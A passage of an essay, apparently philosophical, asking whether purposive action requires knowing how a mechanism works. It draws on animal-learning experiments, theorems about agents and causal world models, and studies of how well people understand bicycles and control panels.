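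This is good evidence that experimenters have mistaken some purposive key presses for habits. It isn't conclusive, because the reanalysis wasn't planned in advance, and using money changed both the reward and the method of devaluing it. People might also pay closer attention when they can lose money.

In the three experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as people who had trained less.

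People may still form habits, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that they usually have time to override them in these tasks. They cite experiments in which the same participants responded out of habit when forced to answer very quickly and according to their goals when they had longer. A person can evidently have a habit while knowing that a different response would serve their goals better.

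The same may be true of a rat. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a page of teaching notes, points out that devaluing the food in Dickinson's experiments reduced lever pressing but didn't stop it. If the rat pressed out of habit, it is odd that the food's value made a difference, but if it pressed to get the food, it is odd that it kept pressing once the food was worthless. The notes conclude that both habitual and goal-directed processes influence what the rat does. This is plausible, though a rat might also keep pressing because its aversion to the food is mild or because there is little else to do in the box.

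Suppose two rats press identical levers for food pellets. One has trained for a few days, and the other for months on a schedule where food barely depends on how fast it presses. If we make the pellets disgusting to both rats and then test them without food, only the first presses less. It had been pressing to get pellets, while the second had been pressing mostly out of habit. Neither rat knows about the wire, so ignorance of the mechanism can't explain why only one has a purpose. Nor can it explain why the same rat passes the test in its first week and fails it months later.

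### Does the rat believe that pressing causes food?

When devaluing the food makes a rat press less, the rat must have somehow connected pressing with the food. Heyes and Dickinson describe this connection as a belief about causation, but it might be less sophisticated. Thinking of pressing might bring pellets to mind, as "salt" makes people think of pepper, and if pellets are now disgusting, the disgust might spread to pressing. Or the rat might have learned that there is more food around when it presses more, without believing that pressing produces the food.

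A belief that pressing *causes* food gives a hungry rat a reason to press. An association alone doesn't. Salt makes us think of pepper, but that gives us no reason to shake a salt cellar when we want pepper. A correlation comes slightly closer to giving a reason, but people who carry umbrellas on wet days don't think that opening one will make it rain. The rat's pressing might therefore depend on the food's value without meeting Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, in which case it would also fail Ducasse's test.

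All three possibilities can supply action-outcome knowledge, and none includes the steps between the press and the pellet. The dispute affects whether the rat has a purpose on the more demanding accounts, but someone arguing that it does needn't show that it knows the mechanism.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised Heyes and Dickinson's approach, arguing that no experiment can test a single belief by itself. If a rat keeps pressing after devaluation, we could conclude that it has no belief about pressing, that the devaluation failed, or that the rat has some other desire we hadn't thought of. They also complained that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to how animals evolved and live in the wild.

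Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single test is decisive and say they acknowledged this in 1990, using the example of thirst. But they worry that people too readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even when the behaviour is a sunflower turning towards the sun. They think no realistic account of animal beliefs will be credible unless some result would count against such an explanation.

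The most detailed part of the dispute concerns omission schedules, on which an action cancels food that would otherwise have arrived. Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that retreated when they approached, so that they could reach it only by walking away, but they kept approaching. Heyes and Dickinson took this to show that approaching food isn't based on a belief that approaching leads to the food. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain the belief.

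Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal. The signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then arranged that pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon's behaviour went round in a circle:

1. It pecked and got no food.
2. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away.
3. Because the pigeon wasn't pecking, the signal was once again followed by food.
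4. The pigeon started pecking again.

It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

Occasional success can't explain this pattern. If the pigeon pecked because it thought pecking brought food, then getting food without pecking should have made it peck less. Instead, it made the pigeon start pecking again. The pigeon also had ample opportunity to learn that holding back worked, since it had held back and got the food. The pecking seems to depend on whether the signal predicts food, regardless of what pecking does.

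This is a good answer to Allen and Bekoff's suggestion about occasional success, but it doesn't show that pigeons never act for a purpose, or that the rat's lever press is like the pigeon's peck. The pigeon might also have pecked because it wanted food and had learned that food was coming, even if it didn't believe that pecking would produce it. People who want a shy cat on their lap sometimes do much the same. The cat comes while they sit still and leaves when they reach for it. They want the cat, but they reach without taking into account that reaching has driven it away before.

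Allen and Bekoff could say that the pigeon's wish for food is still a real mental state, even if it produces behaviour that makes no sense. They also suggested that an action might be a sign of a belief or desire without following from it rationally. Heyes and Dickinson accept this possibility but ask how we could distinguish such an action from one with no belief or desire behind it. Behaviour that suits an animal's usual surroundings isn't enough to show a belief or desire, because evolution can produce it without any reasoning by the animal. A chick in the wild nearly always reaches food by walking towards it, so only an unnatural arrangement, such as a retreating bowl, can show whether the chick walks towards food because doing so works.

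This is a strong argument for strange experiments, but it doesn't show that an animal that fails one lacks beliefs. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, argues that scientists shouldn't settle what counts as a belief before they have compared many animals. Early chemists recognised gold by its colour, density and hardness before they knew its atomic structure. If they had defined gold by its colour, they might have excluded some gold and included other materials. Tests for belief could be useful in the same provisional way. A rat that passes the devaluation test has something worth investigating, even if we later decide not to call it a belief.

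Even Heyes, in *Simple minds* (2012), warns against assuming that explanations by association are more likely to be right than explanations that involve thinking, though she also warns against ignoring associations. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in a particular context without being able to use the same information everywhere else. A rat might know that pressing brings food but use that knowledge only at the lever. Her view still requires that the animal be able to get things wrong, which fits the rat that keeps pushing where its lever used to be.

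Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs* reports the more generous conclusion that rats show flexible behaviour caused by beliefs. This is the view of the philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen, who proposed four criteria for animal belief in 2020, beginning with the flexible use of information about the world. One food-rewarded lever press is a narrow basis for that conclusion, which would be more convincing if the rat could also use what it knows about causes when it wasn't acting itself.

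### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks a rat can act for a purpose without being aware of any reason for what it does. He distinguishes "information-based but unreflective" actions from actions done for reasons. In an unreflective action, the agent wants a result and does something that is in fact a sensible way to get it. An agent acting for a reason also sees something as a reason for the action and acts partly because of that. He counts the rat's lever press as unreflective, since rats probably don't think about reasons as reasons.

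Butterfill's evidence is the incentive-learning experiment. He describes a rat that becomes averse to sugar water but doesn't encounter it again until it is back at the lever. The rat presses as vigorously as one that still likes sugar water, and stops once some arrives and it finds that it can't stand the stuff. Butterfill argues that an association between pressing and something the rat is now averse to should have reduced the pressing from the start. He concludes that the rat was still trying to get the sugar water because it didn't know about its own aversion.

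This oddly reverses the usual test, in which vigorous pressing after devaluation suggests a habit. A habit would explain most of what Butterfill describes. If the sight of the lever triggers the press, the rat will press however it feels about sugar, and a disgusting mouthful after a press could weaken the habit. Balleine and Dickinson's experiment avoids this problem because some of their rats tasted the sugar again *before* a test in which pressing brought none. Those rats pressed less than rats that hadn't tasted it again, and a habit doesn't explain why. Butterfill could make a better argument by relying on this difference.

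One of Butterfill's examples challenges Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Butterfill thinks that Tom acts irrationally but purposively. If so, someone can act for a purpose while believing that the action won't achieve it. But it is hard to accept this description of Tom without adding something to it. He may hope against his better judgement that she will be impressed this time, in which case he thinks overtaking has at least some chance of working. Or he may be trying to feel impressive, which overtaking does achieve. If he thinks it has no chance of impressing her and he has no other aim, it isn't clear what makes it an attempt to impress her rather than something he does because her presence excites him.

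In another example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows her purpose, but at first she doesn't know why a kiss should console him. It might be the softness of her lips or the solidarity it expresses. Later she works it out and carries on kissing him, and Butterfill says that she is now acting for reasons she is aware of. This doesn't show that the more reflective kind of purposive action requires mechanism knowledge. The vending machine customer knowingly acts for a good reason, that pressing the button will get her some chocolate. Ayesha could likewise have kissed Tom for the reason that kisses console him, without working out why they do.

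## Causal understanding and success under new conditions

A rat can feed itself knowing only that pressing a lever brings food, as long as nothing changes. Causal understanding becomes useful when conditions change, because an agent that knows what depends on what can work out what to do without trying it first. An electrician, for example, could do this with a doorbell she had never rung.

Failure after a change is therefore evidence about how much an animal understands, but it is much weaker evidence about purpose, as is persistence with a moved lever.

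### Learning from one's own acts, from others and from nature

Blaisdell uses a barometer to show the difference between predicting an event and bringing it about. A falling reading is a good sign of rain because a drop in air pressure causes both. A child who thinks that the reading causes the weather can discover her mistake by setting the needle higher and finding that the sun doesn't come out. A causal model represents which things depend on which, so it has to correctly predict what happens when somebody moves the needle, as well as what usually follows a low reading.

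The philosopher James Woodward distinguishes three levels of causal understanding:

1. An agent with an *egocentric* view knows what its own acts bring about, but doesn't realise that the same relationship holds when anyone else acts.
2. An agent with an *agent-causal* view knows that the relationship also holds when others act, so it can learn from watching them.
3. An agent with a *fully causal* view knows that the relationship also holds in nature, when nobody acts at all.

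Ducasse's example is a boy who shakes an apple tree to bring down apples. If he knows only that apples fall when he shakes it, he has the egocentric view. He has at least the agent-causal view if he got the idea from watching his sister, and the fully causal view if he got it from seeing the wind shake the tree. In each case he shakes the tree in order to get apples, so the egocentric view is enough for his purpose. None of the three views includes knowing how shaking breaks a stalk.

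Blaisdell notes that theories of causal intervention treat a person turning on a light much like a falling book that hits the switch and turns it on. But an animal may be able to learn from only some of these events. Thorndike's cats learned nothing from watching each other pull a loop, so if they had any causal knowledge, it may have been only egocentric, meaning limited to the effects of their own actions.

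Four-year-olds can learn what causes what by watching other people act. In an experiment by Alison Gopnik and colleagues that Blaisdell describes, children saw two puppets on sticks move together several times. They couldn't see what connected the puppets, or tell from this movement which one made the other move. The experimenter then visibly moved one puppet while the other stayed still. When she asked which puppet was "special", meaning that it made the other move, 78 per cent of the children chose the one she hadn't moved.

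### Rats that sounded a tone themselves

In 2006 Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats distinguish between something they have caused and a sign of something else. The experiment had three stages:

1. The rats saw a light come on and then heard a tone.
2. In separate sessions, they saw the same light and then got food.
3. They found a lever in the box that they had never seen before. For half the rats, pressing it sounded the tone. The others heard the tone at times that had nothing to do with their own pressing.

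If the rats formed a causal model in which the light causes both the tone and the food, a rat that merely hears the tone should infer that the light has probably been on and that there may be food. A rat that has just sounded the tone itself has no reason to infer this. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this rat to someone who has pressed her own doorbell and so can't treat the chime as good evidence of a caller.

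The rats that sounded the tone put their noses into the food tray less often than the rats that only heard it. Blaisdell and colleagues also trained rats with the tone before the light and the light before food. If these rats thought that the tone led to the light and then to food, it shouldn't matter whether they sounded it themselves. Those that sounded it and those that only heard it searched the tray about equally often. Rats for which the tone and light had never occurred together didn't search the tray in response to the tone.

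Blaisdell concludes that rats can use their own actions to reason about causes. He allows that they may have acquired the necessary beliefs through ordinary associative learning. Rats act on things from infancy, and they may learn from the feeling of acting that they caused what follows.

Other psychologists doubt that the rats reasoned. Dwyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and recorded contact with the lever as well as visits to the tray. The rats that sounded the tone spent more time at the lever, so they may have been too busy to search for food, an effect called response competition. Dwyer and colleagues also found a similar difference among rats trained with the tone before the light, where the causal model predicts none.

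Bowers and Timberlake prefer a third explanation, from the study of behaviour systems, which treats an animal's feeding behaviour as an organised sequence. A hungry rat roams, pokes its nose into places that might hold food, and then grabs and bites anything the size of its prey. A lever is about that size, so a rat that grabs it is near the peak of the sequence and has just finished poking around. If the tone starts then, the rat will visit the tray less during it, whatever the rat believes about the light.

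To compare the three explanations, they tested 20 rats and recorded their behaviour continuously, including before the tone. Rats that had sounded the tone themselves again visited the tray less during it than the other rats did. But just before the tone, they had visited the tray more than the others, by almost as much.

Response competition doesn't explain this well. Delay alone could account for the reduced searching only if contact with the lever had delayed the rats by about 14 seconds, although the tray was only 5 centimetres away. These rats also spent at least as much time at the far end of the box as the others did, which would be surprising if they couldn't leave the lever.

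The results are a problem for the causal model too. Among the rats whose lever did nothing, visits to the tray also rose before they touched the lever and fell around the moment of contact. No tone had changed their beliefs about the light, so the feeding sequence can produce much of the pattern by itself. The original reasoning also has a flaw. The rats could see that the light was off during the test, so if they thought that only the light brought food, even those that merely heard the tone should have expected none. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that a model with an unseen cause of both tone and food would avoid this problem.

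However, the researchers built the mathematical versions of the rival theories themselves, and their own model has more adjustable parameters, although it still did better on a measure that penalises this. A defender of the causal model could accept that rats feed in sequences and still claim that they expect less food after sounding the tone. It would be useful to make equally detailed recordings of rats trained with the tone before the light, because the feeding sequence should reduce their searching too.

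Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to Learn About Effects of One's Actions*, tested whether rats learn differently about a signal they can produce themselves. In one experiment, a signal came before food eight times a day. One rat in each pair could also produce the signal by touching a lever, but no food followed when it did, so it had a chance to discover that the signal didn't cause the food. Across the study, producing the signal changed how much the rats moved around but not the responses they directed at food, which makes it hard to tell what they had learned about causes.

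Bowers and Timberlake don't conclude that rats lack causal reasoning, since rats could have that ability even if a theory about it is wrong. The dispute matters little to the question of purpose. A rat might be very bad at inferring the light from the tone and still press a lever because pressing brings food.

### Food in a tube with a trap

The trap-tube task tests more directly whether an animal knows how its action works. Food lies inside a clear tube open at both ends, and the animal can push it out with a stick. A hole partway along the tube's floor leads to a trap. The animal must insert the stick at the end that lets it push the food away from the hole.

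Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four capuchin monkeys in 1994. Three never learned it, and the fourth, Roberta, learned it only after about 80 trials. The trap was in the middle of the tube, so the correct end for the stick was always the one further from the food. The experimenters then gave her a tube with the trap closer to one end. The food still lay beside the hole, but she now had to use the end nearer to the food. She kept using the further end and lost the food on most trials.

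So Roberta had learned a rule about distance that happened to work in the first tube. Blaisdell takes her failure as clear evidence that she didn't understand how the trap affected which way the food had to move. Her failure doesn't show that she had no purpose, because using the further end had been a good way to get food in the first tube, and she may well have been using it for that reason.

Two of five chimpanzees, Sheba and Darrell, solved both the first tube and the one with the trap closer to an end, so they can't have been following Roberta's rule. But "push the food away from the hole" works in both tubes, and following it doesn't require knowing that unsupported things fall. Blaisdell reports that other researchers have disputed what the chimpanzees understood. Later studies avoided some of the problems and tend to support the view that apes have some grasp of causes, though the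 samples were small.

Seed and colleagues gave rooks, birds in the crow family, a version of the trap-tube task with two traps. The stick was already in the tube, with a disc on either side of the food, so a bird could move the food either way by pushing or pulling. One trap caught the food and the other was harmless. In one type of tube, the food slid over the harmless trap. In the other, the harmless trap had no bottom, so the food fell through to where the bird could reach it. Seven of the eight rooks learned to get the food from the first type they were given, and those seven then did almost perfectly on the other type.

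The birds' success may not show understanding, because both tubes contained the same harmful trap and the birds might simply have learned to avoid it. Seed and colleagues therefore made two more tubes, each containing only the two traps that had been harmless. They plugged the ends of one tube, so that the bird could get the food only through the bottomless trap. They lowered the other to the floor, so that food stayed in the bottomless trap and the bird had to slide the food over the other trap. Only one bird consistently did well on these tubes.

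The last two tubes are a good control because a bird that had learned only what to avoid would have no basis for choosing. The successful rook probably knew something about why food gets stuck, although we can't conclude much about rooks in general from one bird. The others probably knew only that pulling the food away from a particular trap brings it out.

Their failure doesn't show that they weren't trying to get the food, just as the woman's failure didn't show that she wasn't trying when she waved at the washroom mirror after the plumber had moved the sensor.

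Success in the tube doesn't prove that an animal has a purpose, either. The sight of the harmful trap might trigger a pull in the other direction whether or not the rook wants the food. Counting the tubes a rook can solve doesn't help to decide between these explanations, but outcome devaluation could.

### Reasons that apply only in some contexts

Hurley thinks that an animal's reasons can be tied to one context, and she calls such contexts "islands of practical rationality". On her view, an animal acts for a reason only if it can try a different means to the same end, or use the same means for a new end. Conceptual abilities also let someone take a piece of information apart and reuse its elements in a completely different setting, but Hurley argues that acting for a reason does not require this.

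Suppose a monkey sees that A dominates B and that B dominates C, works out that A dominates C, and behaves accordingly. The same monkey might be unable to use similar information about a third tree to work out that one tree has more fruit than another. Hurley presents this only as a possibility, but if such monkeys exist, their failure with trees is no reason to deny that they understand the relation between A and C.

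She also describes an experiment in which Sarah Boysen let a chimpanzee named Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the dish Sheba pointed to, and Sheba got the remaining one. Sheba kept pointing to the dish with more sweets and so kept getting fewer. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number, but she repeated her old mistake when the sweets returned. Boysen also co-wrote the trap-tube study with chimpanzees, so this is probably the same Sheba who solved both tubes.

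Hurley thinks that the numerals gave Sheba a reason that she couldn't use when looking at sweets. Alternatively, Sheba may have known that she should point to the smaller amount, but couldn't stop herself from pointing to the larger pile of sweets. Against this alternative, Hurley cites a later experiment in which chimpanzees had to choose between a numeral and a dish of sweets. If their problem were resisting sweets, this choice should have been especially hard, yet three of the five did as well as they did with two numerals. The other two did no better than chance, with one favouring sweets and the other numerals, so the same explanation may not fit every chimpanzee.

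People also have trouble applying their skills in new conditions. When psychologists ask people which cards to turn over to test an abstract rule such as "if D, then 3", 90 to 95 per cent answer wrongly. People do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Hurley suggests that someone who catches a cheat under this second kind of rule acts for a reason of her own, even though she fails the abstract version.

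The objection to Hurley is that a reason must be somewhat general. If an animal makes one movement in one situation and can do nothing else with what it has learned, we seem to have no grounds for saying it acts for a reason. Bennett's simple rule linking a stimulus to a movement would explain everything it does. We would also struggle to say what counted as a mistake, because the animal could equally well be following a narrower rule correctly.

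Hurley accepts much of this. She doubts that a creature could act for a reason it can't generalise at all, but she requires only some ability to generalise within limited contexts. She doesn't say exactly how much is enough.

However, her view requires flexibility about means and ends, and an animal that does poorly on a new tube often lacks a different kind of generality. A rat shows some flexibility about means and ends if it presses a lever for food, pulls a chain when that brings food instead, and stops when it no longer wants any. To solve a new tube, an animal has to carry over knowledge about holes and falling food. Roberta could lack that knowledge and still be flexible about means and ends. The objection would be much stronger if Roberta also kept using the stick when she wasn't hungry, or when she could simply pick up the food.

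### When success requires a causal model

There is a precise sense in which an agent can't succeed under enough changes without a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about this. It uses the idea of *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible agent would. Their main assumptions are:

1. A finite set of variables, linked by cause and effect, describes the environment.
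2. The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect any of the variables its success depends on.
3. The best decision depends on what the environment is like, so no single choice is always best.
4. The agent has low regret after every change in a very large set. A change may fix any variable at some value or shift it, and may do so only with a certain probability. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions.

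Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such environments, someone who knew what the agent would choose after each change could work out a causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. The model is exact if the agent always chooses perfectly, but if the agent has a little regret, the model is approximate and may omit some weak causes. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can keep its regret low.

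Suppose Ann decides whether to take an umbrella without looking outside. She scores 1 if she takes it on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, so she should take it when the chance of rain is above 0.5. Low air pressure causes rain with probability 0.8 and also makes her barometer fall. It rains on fewer than half of all days.

First, someone turns the barometer to "rain" by hand and tells Ann about the change. To keep her regret low, she has to ignore the reading and leave the umbrella at home. Her choice shows that she doesn't treat the barometer as a cause of rain.

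Next, imagine a machine that makes the pressure low but also keeps the day dry with probability *q*. The chance of rain is now 0.8 × (1 − *q*). If Ann chooses perfectly, she stops taking the umbrella when this falls to 0.5, at *q* = 0.375. An observer who finds out where she stops can calculate how strongly low pressure causes rain:

0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

If Ann stops at *q* = 0.4 instead, she sometimes scores as little as 0.48 on average when she could have scored 0.52. The observer's estimate is then 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. So a little regret leads to a small error in the model. The proof similarly finds the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best choice switches.

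Real people with umbrellas rarely meet these assumptions. Many don't know what air pressure is, yet they take umbrellas to stay dry. The theorem concerns how well an agent would do across a huge range of changes, most of which will never happen.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To keep making good decisions without practice, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The conclusion covers only robust control, so it gives a sceptic about the rat less support than it might seem to. A doctor who would make poor decisions on the new ward can still treat patients on the old one in order to make them better.

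As it stands, the theorem also doesn't cover the rat's lever. Pressing the lever affects whether food arrives, and the rat's success depends on the food, which violates the second assumption. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow the agent's actions to affect its environment. They keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The chance that an action leads from one state to another stays constant. The agent's goals can be sequences of up to *n* steps or choices between such sequences. Its failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below the best possible chance, so an agent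 with δ = 0.1 always has at least 90 per cent of that chance.

They prove that an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate the probability *p* that an action will lead from one state to another, with an error no greater than:

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *p* is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.60 for two-step goals, which is nearly useless, but about 0.06 for 101-step goals. An agent that can reliably pursue long goals must therefore make choices that reflect the environment quite accurately.

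A simplified example shows how the observer gets the estimate. Suppose each press of a lever brings food with probability *p* = 0.8. The agent can aim to get food from more than *k* of its next 100 presses, or from at most *k*, and it first turns right or left to show which it has chosen. It should aim for more than *k* if *k* is 70, and for at most *k* if *k* is 90. A perfect agent changes its choice when *k* is about 80, so the observer can infer that *p* is about 0.8.

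The proof needs only a small set of these choices, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that can't see everything in their environment.

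Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of these probabilities. If pressing is the best way to get food, the agent should press whether the chance of food is 5 per cent or 90 per cent. It needs no such model to make the best choice, and the rat's situation is much closer to this case than to a goal of 101 steps.

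Even the model that the many-goals theorem requires is mostly action-outcome knowledge. It gives the probability of each result of each action in each state, but it needn't explain why those results occur. If two things change together, the model may not specify which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. The model in the 2024 theorem comes closer to mechanism knowledge because it includes the links between an initial cause and the final result, but it doesn't explain why each link works.

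The theorems show that someone could extract the information in an agent's model from its choices, but not that the agent consults the model or even knows anything in the ordinary sense. Nor do they let us infer from a failure that an agent has no model, since an agent with an accurate model might plan badly. Independently of the theorems, Roberta's failure with the second tube is evidence that she didn't understand the trap, because it fits the distance rule so well.

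Neither theorem counts against the vending machine customer's purpose, because neither has anything to do with why an agent performs a single act.

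## What people know about the devices they use

The vending machine customer is a good counterexample only if people like her don't know how their machines work. It seems obvious that they don't, but a sceptic could say that they know more than they can easily put into words, and that this sets them apart from the rat. Psychologists have measured what people know about ordinary devices and, in a few cases, how much that knowledge helps them operate the devices.

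### Rating one's own understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
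3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these items, showing how each step led to the next.
4. They tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers later found it in experts and children. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied it in children from kindergarten to fourth grade, with 48 children in each of three grades.

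People overestimated their knowledge much less when the question was about a fact, the plot of a film or a procedure such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of making an international phone call. Most people are roughly right about whether they could make one, but they may be surprised to find that they can't explain how a toilet works. So people judge their knowledge of what to do much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms.

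People may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its mechanism works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" She wants to know what to press, and an explanation of radio waves would not help her. The phrase "grasps how it achieves the goal" is ambiguous in the same way, which may be why the sceptic's first premise sounds reasonable.

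An action can have a purpose even if the agent doesn't think she understands how it works, so that premise can't be rescued by requiring only that she think so, as the illusion might suggest. The customer may meet this requirement, and the rat presumably doesn't. A participant who has just found out that she can't explain a zip no longer meets it, but after lowering her rating she still does up the zip on her coat in order to keep warm.

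But a fall in ratings is only indirect evidence of ignorance. People may lower their ratings because writing an explanation was hard work or because the expert's version was much better than theirs. An experimenter has to test people on the device itself to find out what they know.

### Where the bicycle chain goes

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested people's understanding of how bicycles work. She gave them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. In case they knew the answer but couldn't draw it, she also asked them to choose the correct picture from four for each part. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

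| Who took the test | Number of people | Made a drawing error | Chose a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts who knew the test was about how bicycles work | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Keen cyclists | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |

Lawson expected the second group to do better than the first because she had urged its members to think about what the pedals and chain do. They did worse, mostly because the group included more women, who made more errors than men. Men reported repairing bicycles more often, but this didn't seem to explain the whole difference between men's and women's errors.

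Nearly all these people could ride. Even among those who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned to, and 45 per cent owned a bicycle. Lawson notes that a rider needs to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down drives her forward, but doesn't need to know what the chain does. *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding* makes the same point and adds that someone may need to know what each part does to diagnose and fix a fault.

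The results support the claim that people often don't know how their machines work, but they don't show that everyone is ignorant. More than half of the first group drew a workable bicycle, and most of the cyclists had no trouble, although *Causal reasoning without mechanism* says that even experienced cyclists can't reliably draw the mechanism. Lawson's cyclists may have been unusually knowledgeable, since she recruited 31 of them at the annual meeting of a cycling campaign. Still, the reply to the sceptic needs only one person who rides to the shops to buy milk and thinks the chain goes around both wheels.

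The results for people who could look at a real bicycle suggest that some of the ignorance is a failure of memory. We don't need to remember where the chain is if we can look down and see it, so it is fair to say that the knowledge is available whenever we need it. This isn't true of the vending machine, whose works are behind a steel door.

Knowing where the chain goes is also only a small part of understanding how a bicycle works. Lawson mentions that even physicists disagree about why bicycles are stable and how they steer. If riding a bicycle for a purpose required understanding all of that, it isn't clear that anyone has ever done it.

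People can also have the wrong theory of how a device works. Lawson takes an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, who noticed that people often turn a thermostat all the way up to heat a cold room quickly. Norman thinks they do this because they misunderstand how a thermostat works. They are still turning it up to get warm, and their false belief is part of the reason they turn it so far.

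People sometimes know how a mechanism works but don't use what they know. Lawson, a scuba diver, once swam out to a boat to fetch lead weight belts for herself and two friends. She put on her own belt, took one of the others in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She had carried such belts for years and knew that her own was just heavy enough to offset the buoyancy of her suit. Afterwards she could easily explain why she had sunk, but she had not used this knowledge when she entered the water to take her friends their belts.

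### Learning a control panel with and without a diagram

People may not need to know how a device works to use it, but we would expect that knowledge to help. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, measured its effect on operators. They built a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. The operator's goal was to make one of the lights flash. The normal procedure was to turn on the power, set the knob to one of two positions, press the matching button, wait for the flashes, and then reset the controls.

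Forty people learned ten procedures for operating a control panel, two for normal use and eight for malfunctions. Half of them, the rote group, learned only which controls to operate. The others first studied a diagram and a description that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. They were told that power flowed from the ship through a booster into two stores, that a knob selected a store, and that a button sent its energy to the weapon. Both groups then had the same training in the procedures.

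The people who had studied the diagram took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group, and made about half as many errors during training. Across three later tests, they used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the rote group. They also carried out the procedures they had learned in about 17 seconds, compared with 20 for the rote group. After a week, their lead in accuracy was smaller, with 78 per cent compared with 71.

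The two groups differed most in finding short cuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps in some of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, nothing would make the weapon fire, and the operator could report the fault at once. The training had told people to set the knob and press the button anyway. A week later, those who knew the diagram took a short cut 48 per cent of the time when one was available, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

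However, studying the diagram took an average of 1,141 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. Someone who only wanted to finish the training quickly would have done better to learn by rote. The rote group also did well when nothing was wrong with the device. After a week, it got the two normal procedures right 95 and 87 per cent of the time, against 99 and 97 per cent for the diagram group.

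Knowing the diagram even made people more likely to decide, without ever pressing the button, that the device wouldn't work. This mistake accounted for roughly 50 of the diagram group's 174 errors, but only about 15 of the rote group's 300. The diagram group probably trusted their reasoning about the lights too much, whereas someone with nothing to reason from would just press the button. Almost nobody in either group handled one fault correctly. The main store's light was on, so the weapon itself had to be broken, but most people went on to try the second store.

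In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the diagram all began with the main store, which takes at least seven actions, and they averaged 7.4 actions to make the light flash. Four of the other five began with the second store, which takes only five actions, but they averaged 26. They pressed buttons with the power off, pressed both at once, or pressed the one that didn't match the knob. When faults appeared, some decided that the device was random or that the experimenter was tricking them.

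By their last round of practice, though, the people without the diagram needed no more actions than the people with it, about eight for each fault. They took longer to learn but ended up operating the panel equally well.

Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowing how a device works helps when it lets the user work out what to do. It is useful for learning an unfamiliar device, coping with a fault, pursuing a new goal or rebuilding a half-forgotten procedure. They think telephone users don't need it, because the few things a caller has to do are obvious enough without it. Even experts may seldom use their knowledge of the mechanism, since they have learned what to do in most situations, including abnormal ones.

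### Which facts about the device helped

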